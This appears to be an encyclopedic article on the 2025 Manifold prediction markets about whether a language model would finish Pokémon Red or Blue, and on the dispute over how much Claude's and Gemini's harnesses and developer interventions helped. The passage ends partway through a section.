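# The 2025 prediction markets on AI beating Pokémon, and the dispute over how much the harness helped

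## Claude's Pokémon stream and the markets it prompted, February to April 2025

In 2025 users of Manifold, a prediction-market website, bet on whether and when a large language model, an AI model trained mainly to predict text, would finish a Pokémon game. The models in question could also accept images. The betting started after the AI company Anthropic began streaming its model Claude playing *Pokémon Red* in February. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to finish, completing the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue* on 2 May in an independent developer's stream. Traders then disagreed over how much of the work Gemini had done and how much the software around it had done. The creator of the main market refused to count that completion, and the market paid out only on 10 June, after Gemini had finished a second time.

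The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to the game. It determines what the model sees and which tools it has, and it stores the model's memory. An LLM takes in text and images and puts out text, so it needs some kind of harness to play a video game, but people disagreed about how much help the harness should give.

### The game and where language models get stuck

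*Pokémon Red* is a 1996 role-playing game for Nintendo's Game Boy. The player walks a character through towns, caves and roads, catches creatures and uses them to fight other trainers. To finish the game, the player must earn eight badges, one from each gym leader, and then beat five trainers in a row: the four members of the Elite Four and the Champion, who is the player's rival. *Blue* is the same game apart from a few creatures that appear in only one of the two versions.

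Battles gave the models less trouble than walking did, since the game presents battles largely as text and menus. *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous tester's account of running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on a basic version of Claude's harness, reports that all three struggled in the first room of the game. They usually headed for the bed or a potted plant, said it was the staircase, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions before reaching the real stairs more or less by accident. The tester found all three hopeless at any route more complicated than a straight line.

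This weakness made it hard for Claude to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels that the player must get through early in the game. According to *Research Notes*, Claude once took 69 hours, partly because it had concluded that another path led around the cave and kept looking for it in a blank rock wall.

Later in the game, the player must pay to enter the Safari Zone and can take only a limited number of steps per visit. Surf, the move that lets the player cross water, is inside, and a player who gets lost before finding it has to pay again. A trader on Manifold's *What will happen during the first run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* pointed out that *Red* has a finite amount of money available before the Elite Four, so a model that wandered for long enough could in principle run out and be unable to finish the game.

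Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, has gates that open when the player pushes boulders onto switches. The player must work out which switch to press next and then plan a sequence of pushes on a grid, which is hard for a model that misreads where the walls are.

### Anthropic's stream and Claude's harness

David Hershey, who works with Anthropic's customers, began connecting Claude to *Pokémon Red* in June 2024 as a side project. He wanted to practise building agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a long task by itself. In an interview for MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), he said he tried each new model as it came out. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 got out of the house and "meandered", and the October update got its first Pokémon. He didn't think there was enough to watch until Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

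Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and used Pokémon to advertise it. A chart in Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) showed the older Claude 3.0 Sonnet failing to leave the house where the story begins, and 3.7 Sonnet beating three gym leaders. The public stream opened on Twitch at about the same time. Hershey argued that the game was a good test because most benchmarks consist of one prompt and one answer, while ten hours of continuous work is hard to grade. A gym badge is a clear sign of progress over that time.

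At each step of the stream, Claude received a picture of the screen, wrote out its reasoning, and chose a tool, most often a button press. It then received a new picture but saw nothing in between, so it could not watch the character walk or bump into a tree.

The pictures had an overlay of grid coordinates and coloured squares, red for tiles that block the character and cyan for tiles it can walk on. The harness also read some data directly from the game's memory and passed it to Claude as text. Hershey described this data as the current location and a few other minor things. He told Engadget, for *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, that he had added it to make Claude less confused when it misread the screen.

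Claude also had a navigator, which walked the character to a spot Claude named, as long as it was reachable on the current screen. Hershey called the navigator the only simplification he really made for Claude, though the overlay seems to be another.

Claude took 16,884 actions in roughly the first three days of the stream, which produced far more text and images than a model can hold at once. After every 30 actions, Claude therefore summarised what it had done, and the summary replaced the full record. It kept longer-lasting information in a knowledge base, a set of notes inside its own prompt that it could add to and edit. A second copy of Claude, with separate instructions, acted as a critic. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Julian Bradshaw (2025) described the critic's job as stepping in occasionally to get the main model out of common kinds of failure.

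The anonymous tester behind *Research Notes* added several of these parts one at a time, which gives a rough idea of how much each helped. Without the overlay, the models spent a lot of time trying to walk through walls, and they still sometimes tried with it. The text label giving the current town mattered more than one might expect, because models without it made up a location and acted on it. The critic often broke loops but occasionally picked up an error from the main model and repeated it. Claude rarely used the navigator in these tests, and the tester judged it mostly a convenience for human viewers, but elsewhere in the same notes wrote that the stream's navigator was "concealing a lot" of Claude's trouble with space. These trials were informal and the prompts changed along the way, so they do not quantify how much any part helped. The tester's ambivalence about the navigator matters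 because one of the markets used that tool as its unit of measurement.

Hershey deliberately kept the harness light. He mostly deleted instructions with each new model, and he told Engadget that he could easily have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, which would have tested only whether Claude follows instructions.

The results were modest. One promising run ended because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. In another, Claude escaped Mt. Moon by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to the nearest Pokémon Center. It then wrongly concluded that it had crossed the cave and deleted its notes on it. Bradshaw reported that by 19 April the current run had reached about 215,000 actions but had made little progress since about action 118,000, almost three weeks earlier. To move forward, Claude had to cut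 down a tree that, according to *Research Notes*, it could not tell from the ones around it. It went back into Mt. Moon, got stuck and dug its way out to the entrance more than a hundred times.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore stopped at three badges out of eight. One answer on a later Manifold market, *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?*, was that Claude would enter Rock Tunnel, "surpassing its progress in any previous run", which implies that no earlier run had got that far. Rock Tunnel comes well before the Safari Zone.

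### Why the bets were about language models

Other kinds of program could already finish the game. Bradshaw noted that a small neural network had beaten *Pokémon Red* that same February. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and receives a numerical reward for behavior its developers want to encourage. They had also tailored the rewards to this game, for example by giving extra reward for exploring a gym the program had not yet beaten. This was still difficult. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a simpler agent of the same type, reports tens of thousands of decisions per attempt to get through a small fraction of the game. Readers of Bradshaw's post also mentioned a hand-written speedrunning bot that had finished the game in under two hours in 2017.

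So a bet on whether "AI" could beat *Pokémon Red* would have been settled before it opened. People wanted to know whether a general model that nobody had trained to play the game could beat it. Claude had learned facts about Pokémon from its training text, such as who the gym leaders are and their order, but Hershey said that Anthropic had not trained it on the game.

### Three markets and what they would count

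Any Manifold user can open a market by writing a question and the rules for settling it. Others then buy YES or NO shares with mana (Ṁ), play money that they cannot cash out. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, so someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects to profit by buying below Ṁ0.60. Buying YES pushes the price up and buying NO pushes it down, and the site displays the price as a percentage chance. According to the note on Manifold's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, the site's forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but that site-wide average doesn't guarantee the accuracy of a market with a handful of traders. The person who opened the market normally also decides whether it resolves YES or NO, so when the rules are loose, traders are betting partly on that person's judgement.

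The stream prompted a lot of betting, some of it on trivia such as whether Claude's Pokémon SHELL would evolve into Blastoise or whether Claude would "go on strike". Three markets were about finishing the game.

The market with the most detailed rules was Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, by a user called Sketchy, who linked to the stream and Anthropic's announcement and offered bounties for improvements to the criteria. Sketchy also had a companion market on Claude alone. The rules required a model to collect all the badges and beat the Elite Four and the rival in any regular Pokémon game. They allowed unlimited attempts, short of "obscene abuse" of saved games, as well as custom prompts and knowledge files. They did not allow training a model specifically on Pokémon or on video games in general.

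Sketchy also barred "assistance or steering mid-game", but a developer could still make general improvements during a run, as long as the model could afterwards have played from start to finish without further changes. On 3 March Sketchy confirmed that such improvements were allowed and that hints aimed at a specific obstacle were not. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, since developers tend to notice a general weakness when the model is stuck on something specific.

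The remaining condition allowed only minimal "non-LLM programmatic assistance". Sketchy considered Claude's automatic pathfinding "a little bit cheating" and used it as the yardstick: "Something roughly twice as bad would maybe start to not count." Nobody had measured how much the pathfinding helped, so nobody could say what would be twice as bad. The condition also limited only ordinary code. Read literally, it did not restrict the use of a second copy of a model with detailed instructions for one kind of puzzle, because that copy is an LLM.

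BraydonDymm's Manifold market, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, would resolve YES if another LLM completed *Pokémon Red* before any version of Claude did, and NO if Claude came first or if no LLM finished before the market closed. The model had to play without human help "beyond initial prompting, scaffolding (tool-use allowed) and setup". The rules set no upper limit on the harness, but the help had to be in place at the start. They mentioned only *Red*, although the rival Gemini stream was playing *Blue*.

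On Manifold, Steve Sokolowski asked by which date any model would finish *Red* or *Blue*. His market, *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer...*, listed 20 deadlines from 22 April to 15 September, each with its own price. One version of a model had to play the whole game, but its developer could change the settings during the run. On 11 April Sokolowski added that a run would be disqualified if a human pressed a button or told the model to take a specific action. Rewriting the prompt during a run was allowed, for example to use eight memory files instead of four. This was more lenient than BraydonDymm's wording, which permitted only initial help.

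### Complaints about Claude's own harness

The developer described Claude as playing the game "entirely on its own", a description BGR quoted in *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession*. Some traders disputed this even in the early weeks. One wrote under BraydonDymm's market that Claude was already getting too much help. Human players had to keep everything in their heads, the trader argued, while Claude had the information constantly printed and updated for it, plus a pathfinding tool and 25 years of published walkthroughs in its training data. The same trader warned that if other companies joined in, the race could become a contest over who writes the best harness. A reply described an extreme case, an "AI" that reads the game's random seed from memory and looks up the winning sequence of button presses for it.

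A trader on Manifold's first-run market called the memory access and the navigator cheating and wanted Anthropic to stop the stream until it had a better model. The trader also objected that the model had read walkthroughs, but this part of the complaint seems weaker, because walkthroughs were apparently not much use to a model that could not find the door. In the tests behind *Research Notes*, all three models knew how the game opens and still spent hundreds of actions acting on mistaken beliefs that contradicted that knowledge.

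The same traders doubted that even this much help would be enough, usually because of the Safari Zone. One thought it probably impossible for Claude without very specific hints from the streamer. Another called it "the true AI run killer" and expected Claude not to finish because of it. A third noted that *Pokémon Yellow* lets in a player with no money and that *Blue* has a creature that can earn extra money in battle, but Claude was playing *Red*, so neither could help it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not finish, as they expected, but it never got as far as the Safari Zone.

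### Prices up to 19 April

BraydonDymm's race stood at 44% on Manifold on 1 March, with five traders. It was at 38% on 10 March, with six, and at 41% on 16 April, with ten. Trading totalled Ṁ505 by then, about half of the Ṁ1,000 that the site was offering to anyone who opened an account.

The price moved very little during the period in which Gemini overtook Claude. By mid-April viewers were asking on Reddit why Gemini had been so much more successful. On 19 April Bradshaw said Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game, but stressed that the two harnesses were too different for a fair comparison. The flat price was not necessarily a mistake, since NO also covered the case in which nobody finished, and a completion of *Blue* might not have counted. But the market gained only four new traders in five weeks, so the price may have stayed flat because hardly anyone was updating it.

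Sokolowski's market on 19 April had 16 traders. Its prices are cumulative, since completion by one deadline also means completion by every later one. Traders gave a 3% chance of completion by 30 April, 4% by 8 May, 10% by 30 June and 19% by 23 August. For later deadlines the chance rose more steeply, to 32% by 31 August, 34% by 8 September and 54% by 15 September.

The difference between the prices for two neighbouring deadlines gives the chance of a finish between them. For the week after 8 September that chance was 20%, compared with 34% for the more than four and a half months before it, though there was no known reason to single out that week. A trader could have bought YES for 8 September at Ṁ0.34 and NO for 15 September at Ṁ0.46. The pair cost about Ṁ0.80 and would have paid Ṁ1 unless a model finished in exactly those seven days. In a busy market, traders take such offers until they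 disappear. Here the gap was still open, with only Ṁ1,704 of trading spread over 20 deadlines, or about Ṁ85 each. The individual prices therefore deserve little weight, but those for April and May were consistently low, which suggests that these traders expected no finish soon.

Those low prices also reflected uncertainty about the rules. Traders commenting on Manifold were already asking whether the Gemini run was eligible, because its developer was changing the prompts during the run and had told the model that it needed to talk to one character twice. Sokolowski called that "a really fine line". He expected that if Gemini finished, the developer would probably run it again from the start without further changes, which would delay when the market could resolve.

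## Gemini's first completion and what its harness supplied, April to May 2025

Joel Zhang, a 30-year-old software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran the Gemini stream as Joel Z and later published under his full name. On his About page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), he wrote that he picked *Blue* because Claude was already playing *Red* and *Blue* was his first Pokémon game. He thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini would get with better tools.

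Joel Z started the run on 28 March 2025 with an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini beat the Champion on 2 May after 813 hours. The stream's counter recorded roughly 106,500 actions, each one batch of button presses, but it missed about the first 48 hours, so the true number was probably higher. Google also published a time of 406.5 hours for a second run, which Joel Z began on 22 May with a newer version of the model and a harness he had stopped changing.

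### What each part of the harness did

In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, described the first difficulty for a language model playing a game: "What do these pixels mean?" Gemini received a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, as Claude did, but it got little from the image beyond an occasional cue.

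Joel Z's harness read the game's memory and described the surroundings in text, so Gemini was playing Pokémon largely as a text game. The harness labelled each tile by type, such as ground, grass, water, or a tree that the player can cut down. It also labelled warps (doors, stairs and ladders that lead to another map) and gave their destinations. Joel Z removed the pictures for part of the run, and the model played about as well without them, according to *Gemini 2.5*.

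Claude had got stuck at a tree it had to cut. Gemini's harness labelled such trees in the text, so Gemini did not need to see the tree to get past this obstacle. In *Research Notes*, an anonymous tester suspected that Gemini might have got further only because it could see the tree.

Gemini also had trouble remembering places. The harness kept a map of everything it had explored, with a counter on each tile for the character's visits. Tiles that Gemini had not yet seen stayed blank, and the prompt included an instruction to explore. Joel Z did not consider the map cheating, because human players build a map in their heads and current models cannot. The trials in *Research Notes* support his claim about the models. When the tester asked them to draw their own maps, the results were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates. Replacing the screenshot with accurate data about walls did not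 help much.

The harness also computed which tiles the character could currently reach and gave Gemini the list, according to a summary that a trader quoted on Manifold. Ordinary code produced the list, which kept Gemini from planning routes to places blocked by walls or water.

The list did not include a route. For that, Gemini could call the pathfinder, a sub-agent, meaning a second copy of the model with its own prompt and one narrow job. Joel Z's stream described it as simulating breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest route through a grid. The search marks the starting tile 0, every open tile next to it 1, every unmarked open tile next to those 2, and so on until it reaches the target. Here # is a wall, and the target is the tile marked 7:

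```
0  1  #  7
1  2  #  6
#  3  4  5
```

The target is three columns to the right of the start, but the wall makes the shortest route seven steps long. Tracing the numbers back from 7 to 0 gives the route: right, down, down, right, right, up, up. A model that heads straight for the target walks into the wall. Gemini had particular trouble with mazes like this, where the exit looks close but the way to it leads in another direction.

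A conventional program would finish this search almost instantly. Gemini's pathfinder worked through the map without one, in its written reasoning, often with more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) of text to consider. It found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. Accounts of its instructions differ. The stream's description in April said that it simulated breadth-first search, the June About page said that it could use whatever method it thought best, and Google wrote that the prompt left the algorithm unspecified. Joel Z may have changed the prompt between these accounts, but he did not publish it. Ordinary code had already done part of the search, because a program that lists the reachable tiles has to spread outward from the character much as in the grid above. Gemini therefore knew beforehand that a route existed.

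Gemini used the pathfinder to get through the Safari Zone. A critic of the harness, quoted on Manifold, argued that the map mattered most there because semi-random wandering would never work. Each visit lasts only 500 steps, and the items Gemini needed lay several maps away. Gemini took 17 attempts to get them in the first run. At least one attempt failed because its bag was too full to pick up the item it had come for, not because of navigation.

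The other sub-agent, the Boulder Puzzle Strategist, handled Victory Road. The player can push a boulder but not pull it, so the order of the pushes matters, and one puzzle requires pushing a boulder from the upper right of the floor to a switch at the upper left. The sub-agent's prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a solution. According to the summary on Manifold, the prompt also gave fairly specific instructions on how to reason: look at the gates and switches, decide which puzzles are still unsolved, then plan the pushes. Gemini had written most of the text of both sub-agents' prompts, though a reply under Julian Bradshaw's April post noted that it had done such work when told to and had not designed or tested the harness.

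The rest of the harness handled memory and planning. It had Gemini summarise its history every 100 turns and compress the summaries every 1,000. Gemini also kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal. Every 25 turns another copy of the model, called Guidance Gemini, criticised its play and suggested what to do next. Joel Z called these suggestions a "Walkthrough", but they came from what the model had learned in training and were often wrong. He had considered supplying a real walkthrough early on but decided it would be unfair.

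This part of the harness worked less well, because a false belief could get into the summaries and goals, and Gemini would then keep reading it back as fact. In *Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. Gemini spent many hours looking for tea instead, which the guard wants in the later remakes but which doesn't exist in *Blue*.

### Changes and interventions during the run

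Joel Z did not have this harness on 28 March. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes how the project started from screenshots and buttons, with a human watching the stream and rewriting the harness as problems appeared.

Gemini got the pathfinder on 14 April, while it was stuck in the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base. Floor B3F is a maze of spinner tiles, which send the character sliding in a fixed direction. The stairs Gemini needed were to the south, but it could reach them only by an indirect route. Gemini solved the maze with the pathfinder.

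Joel Z had also told Gemini directly to stay on B3F and solve the maze, which is about as specific as an instruction can be. Bradshaw recounted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that Gemini left the floor anyway.

Another hint in the same building concerned something Gemini did need. To get the Lift Key, the player has to talk twice to a Rocket Grunt, a member of the gang. Joel Z told Gemini about this, which he described as a bug that the developers fixed in *Pokémon Yellow*. Steve Sokolowski, who ran one of the markets, was inclined to be lenient. He wrote on Manifold that a human who didn't know about the bug might never have got past it either.

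Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road without special help. It made slow progress on the third and fourth, so Joel Z added the boulder sub-agent. He wrote that Gemini could occasionally succeed without the sub-agent, and it might have eventually solved the last two puzzles that way, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

Joel Z also made more general changes. He edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because he had noticed that it made things up when it did. He also restricted its use of escape items and corrected glitches, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. One trader passed on low-confidence hearsay from the stream's chat that Gemini had once received an exact position to walk to.

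Viewers asked Joel Z whether all this was cheating. On his About page, he said it was not, because the project was still in development and his changes improved Gemini's decision-making in general. He said he gave no directions for particular places, except for the Lift Key. He also argued that the Claude stream had gone through similar refinement before it went public, while his viewers were watching the process live.

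Joel Z's comparison with Claude is partly fair, since David Hershey had been working on Claude's harness since June 2024. In a chat exchange that Bradshaw copied to Manifold, the accounts behind the two streams discussed the game's oddities, and both harnesses turned out to have special code for places where the character cannot step between high and low ground. But when a developer improves a harness between runs, the next run tests whether the new version can finish the game. Joel Z improved his during the run, so no single version had taken Gemini from the first room to the Champion. His answer also omits the instruction about B3F, and the boulder sub-agent is hard to call a general improvement because it existed for one type of puzzle.

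### Gemini's harness compared with Claude's

On 19 April, two weeks before Gemini finished, Bradshaw put its count at about 68,000 actions, compared with Claude's 215,000. At face value, Gemini had got nearly twice as far in about a third as many actions.

Bradshaw argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that one could not tell from the figures which model was better. Both harnesses gave the model an annotated screenshot, some game-state data, a way to save notes, a critic and help with navigation. But the labels on Gemini's screenshots were more detailed, and only Gemini had a text map. Neither developer had published his full harness, so there may have been other differences that outsiders didn't know about.

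Luck also affected how long a run took. Claude's time to leave Mt. Moon had varied greatly between attempts, depending on where it happened to wander. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then the companies would have released new models.

He did think Claude had one advantage, a navigator that was ordinary code and so did not get lost. Gemini mostly navigated by itself or relied on another copy of Gemini to work out a path.

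One commenter strongly disagreed. Claude's navigator could only reach places on the current screen, so Claude still had to choose a rough direction and when to walk around a wall. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map. Joel Z didn't let it enter unexplored tiles, but the commenter thought that on a map Gemini had already visited, a maze that would take Claude all day would probably take Gemini one or two turns. The commenter also thought Gemini would be less likely to lose track of its goal.

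The commenter seems to be right that Gemini's pathfinder helped more than Claude's navigator. Google's examples include 50-action routes, which are much longer than anything that fits on one Game Boy screen, ten tiles wide and nine high. A trader on Manifold also believed that Claude's information about walls marked gates and doors as unreachable, so Claude couldn't simply trust it. Still, Claude's navigator worked without any reasoning by the model, whereas Gemini's more powerful pathfinder depended on how well Gemini itself could reason.

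Another commenter thought Bradshaw was attacking a claim nobody had made, that the stream was a rigorous test. The commenter thought the stream was obviously for fun and that getting this far with a fairly light harness was an achievement. It also seemed unreasonable to them to demand that Joel Z copy a harness that was not public and whose model was stuck in Mt. Moon.

This objection has some merit. Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, had mentioned in his post that the next best model was using "a different agent harness". But he still ranked the models by badges, noting that the next best had only three, and many readers would take that as a comparison of the models. Joel Z, however, credited the harness when a Reddit user asked why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude, replying, "Better framework, in my opinion."

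### Three models on one harness

Giving the models the same harness would test that opinion, and the anonymous *Research Notes* did this in April with Claude, Gemini and o3.

The tester gave all three models the same content but delivered it differently to each. Claude received the game description as about seven separate pieces of text, while Gemini consistently took the picture into account only when the description was one long piece. OpenAI's o3 often overlooked information returned by a tool, so the tester put it in a follow-up message instead.

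The tester also added memory aids. A model could permanently label a tile, for example to record where a door led, and coloured boxes showed where it had already been. The boxes helped little until the tester told Claude to use them for a depth-first search, which means following a path to its end before backing up to try another. Claude then made a credible attempt at the maze in Viridian Forest, an early area, but lost confidence just short of the exit.

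The models failed in different ways. Claude was the worst at recognizing what was on screen, but the most likely to notice when its own claims were nonsense. Gemini was somewhat better at spotting exits and Pokémon Centers. o3 had the best moments, and once walked straight to the stairs in the first room and picked its first Pokémon about as fast as possible. But it rarely gave up a mistaken belief, and it once took 800 actions, costing about $100, while mistaking something else for a Pokémon Center.

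The tester would not rank Claude above Gemini but wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better either. So the large gap between the two streams had mostly disappeared, as one would expect if Joel Z was right about the harness. The evidence is limited, though, because the tester did not report a fixed number of attempts and the trials covered only the opening of the game. Every 2,000 steps cost about $30 and took a few hours. The results therefore don't show much about which model would have done better in Victory Road.

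*Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, a further release, came out on 27 April. It had a tool for walking to any known place on the map, a separate explorer that was not given the main model's goal, and a critic told to mostly distrust the model's vision. By then this harness provided several of the same kinds of help as Joel Z's. According to the release note, the additions helped "somewhat" but did not make the models amazing at the game.

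Google also reported a test that kept Joel Z's harness but changed the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, progressed much more slowly than 2.5 Pro, even when measured in hours, which favours the faster model. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Flash could not plan routes as long as Pro's and often missed simpler ones. The harness made up for weak vision and memory, but finishing the game also depended on the model. The two sub-agents in particular needed one that could reason through a long problem without losing track.

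### Reactions in May 2025

Before the run ended, Google's head of AI products shared the stream on X and called it "lots of fun to watch", as quoted in Dexerto's *Google Gemini AI is being trained by playing Pokemon*. That headline was mistaken, since Joel Z was prompting a finished model, not training it. When Gemini won, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, posted a clip of the victory.

Joel Z's About page asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, because Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. He also denied that he was racing Claude. Bradshaw had seen no evidence that Google was paying for the run, although Twitch viewers told him that the company had emailed Joel Z and might have helped with credits or usage limits.

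While Gemini was still in Victory Road, TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokémon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models* referred readers to Bradshaw's post for the reasons not to compare the streams. After the win, TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* described the developer's help as light and the nudging as minimal, but also remarked on how much human effort goes into making AI look autonomous. The Decoder wrote that it was unclear whether Gemini could have finished without so much guidance.

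After Google published its account of the run, some coverage turned to how badly Gemini had played. When its Pokémon were low on health, Gemini repeatedly wrote that it had to heal or escape, and its reasoning got worse. Sometimes it stopped using its pathfinder for long stretches. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* led with this "panicking" and the more than 800 hours Gemini had needed.

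## How the markets ruled, May to June 2025

Before Gemini finished the game, traders on Sketchy's market asked whether its harness would qualify. One suggested waiting until the run was closer to the end, when more people would have written about it. Sketchy gave no ruling in advance.

On 2 May Julian Bradshaw reported the win on Manifold and argued in the same comment that it should not count, because Joel Z had made too many substantial changes to the harness during the run. Bradshaw gave the boulder sub-agent as an example. He described the run as deliberately loose and experimental and thought that later runs might qualify. Sketchy agreed that it was "significantly over the boundary of mid-game tweaks", and the market stayed open.

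The boulder sub-agent and Joel Z's instruction to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout both clearly broke Sketchy's ban on help with a specific obstacle, which was enough to reject the run. Sketchy had also required that the model could afterwards finish the game without further changes. Nobody could know on 2 May whether Gemini would finish again with the harness as it then stood. It later did, though with a newer version of the model, so the harness may well have met that condition.

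Sketchy left one question open that day, whether the labelled map was too much help in itself, and wrote "Probably not."

### The second run, or the third

Joel Z started again on 17 May with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06. On 22 May the Claude stream relaunched with Claude 4, and viewers wanted to watch the two models side by side, so he abandoned that attempt and restarted. On his page, Gemini Plays Pokemon, he calls the playthrough that began on 22 May the second run, and Google and Sketchy also called it that. Bradshaw counted the abandoned attempt too, and so called the 22 May playthrough run 3.

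Joel Z promised not to change the prompts or tools this time. He would step in only if Gemini became "hard-stuck due to a system limitation", and he might wait weeks before deciding that it had. He would then fix the problem and restart the game, so a completed run could not include a mid-game intervention. The passage that a trader quoted to Sketchy left out the restart. The resulting note on the market was less strict than Joel Z's terms, because it allowed the developer to intervene if the model was hard-stuck and did not require a restart.

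He had changed the prompt between the two completed runs. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the new prompt told the model to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard its knowledge of events, item locations and where to find each Pokémon. He hoped to prevent mistakes like the search for tea and to get a cleaner test of reasoning. The change seems to have prevented several false memories from other Pokémon games, but Google thought it might also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few critical places.

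The second run took half as long as the first. Gemini got both of the moves it wanted from the Safari Zone in 5 attempts, down from 17. It also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor cave where the player pushes boulders through holes to block fast currents on the floors below. Google thought this was probably the hardest dungeon in the game. Both the model and the harness had changed, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

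### The boulder sub-agent

A trader called DarklyMade asked whether the new run would count. Sketchy replied on 4 June that it probably would. The harness gave the model quite a bit of game-specific help, but the criteria had never disallowed that, and Sketchy saw nothing in it that egregiously removed the need for the model to direct itself.

Another trader, jack, then pointed out how specific the boulder sub-agent's instructions were. Sketchy called it "the worst part to me" but accepted it, because Joel Z had included it from the start of the run and because an LLM was still making the decisions. Sketchy would have taken a different view of an ordinary program that solved the puzzles.

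This ruling follows the written criteria closely, since they barred targeted help only during a run and otherwise limited only ordinary code. jack first thought the harness exceeded the limit on code, but after Bradshaw pointed out that the sub-agent was just Gemini with a different prompt, jack admitted misreading the limit as covering all assistance.

The result is still a little strange, because Joel Z knew to include a boulder sub-agent only from watching Gemini struggle with the boulder puzzles in the first run. The criteria also allowed any number of attempts, so a developer could watch a model get stuck, write help for that obstacle, start over, and repeat this until the harness covered every hard part of the game. The last run would count, even though adding the same help partway through an earlier run would have disqualified that run.

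Starting over tests whether the model can get from the first room to the Champion with the same harness throughout, which is uncertain since a model can get stuck in places it passed without trouble before. But it doesn't show how the model would handle an obstacle its developer hadn't already seen.

### The map and "twice as bad"

The map was harder to defend because ordinary code drew it and worked out which tiles the character could reach. Once the boulder sub-agent was no longer in dispute, jack said these features were the programmatic help that stood out most. Sketchy's rough limit for such help was "twice as bad" as Claude's pathfinding. Sketchy admitted that the map went much further than that pathfinding, but leaned towards thinking it was within the limit.

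Bradshaw argued on Manifold that the map was a kind of knowledge file, which the criteria allowed, because it filled in only as Gemini explored. That is partly right, since Gemini did have to reach a place before it could see it on the map. But Claude wrote its own knowledge base, whereas Gemini's harness filled in the map automatically, so Gemini could not forget to record a door or put it in the wrong place. Bradshaw might have done better to cite "interesting input/output schemes", which Sketchy's list also permitted, since the map mostly translated the screen into text. Neither category obviously covers the calculated list of reachable tiles.

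He also argued that this general kind of harness had to be acceptable, because Sketchy had based the market on Anthropic's own Pokémon results. Claude and OpenAI's o3, which had recently started its own run, had harnesses that supplied the same sort of information from the game's memory, though he thought them less refined. This shows that reading the game's memory was not disqualifying in itself. But Sketchy's limit was on the amount of help, and a harness of a permitted kind could still give too much.

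jack replied that Claude's version was simpler and less reliable, and also brought up the longer reach of Gemini's pathfinder. The pathfinder counts for little under Sketchy's wording, because it was another copy of Gemini and the limit applied only to ordinary code. Gemini actually had less programmatic help than Claude with the walking itself and far more with knowing where things were. By the end of the exchange jack could see arguments both ways, and so could Sketchy.

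After Gemini had finished, Bradshaw relayed a stronger objection from a Discord user called MrCheeze, who had said the automatic map was "more like 100x as much help as Claude's navigator". MrCheeze's main argument was that none of the models could move cleanly enough to get through the Safari Zone without a map of what they had already explored. When asked, MrCheeze said Claude had "no chance" of managing it with its navigator.

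Bradshaw replied that Claude had never reached the Safari Zone, as far as he knew, and might get through by writing down the paths it had tried. He added that o3 had already got through with a similar mapping tool. His point about Claude is reasonable, since nobody had watched it try. But o3's success does little to answer MrCheeze's view that models needed a map, because o3 had one too. Gemini failed there 16 times in its first run and 4 times in its second, even with its map. This suggests that the Safari Zone was hard for Gemini, but it made no attempt without the map, so its record doesn't show whether it needed one.

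The criteria also gave no unit for "twice" or "100x." One could count the steps a tool saves, but that would require comparable runs with and without it. Joel Z had tried removing the pictures from Gemini's input for a while, but there is no report of him removing the map. One could instead measure how much a tool raises the chance of finishing. If a model has almost no chance without a map and a good chance with one, the map's contribution is enormous, which seems to be roughly how MrCheeze saw it. Claude's navigator is also a poor baseline, because the anonymous tester who ran three models on one harness in April had found that Claude rarely used it. If the navigator hardly helped, almost any useful tool would be more than twice as bad.

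The people arguing had little to measure because both harnesses were private, as Bradshaw reminded the others, and jack admitted to not understanding Gemini's in much detail. Sketchy ended the argument by announcing that the run would count with its current setup, but was "on the edge", and that any further assistance would meet with scepticism. There was little evidence behind the ruling as a measure of how much the harness helped, but it told traders how the run would be treated while Gemini was still playing.

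### Two fixes during the run

By then, Joel Z had made two changes to the tools despite the promise not to, and Bradshaw told Sketchy about both. One change made the harness wait for a moving character to clear its route instead of walking into the character. Joel Z considered this a time-saving convenience.

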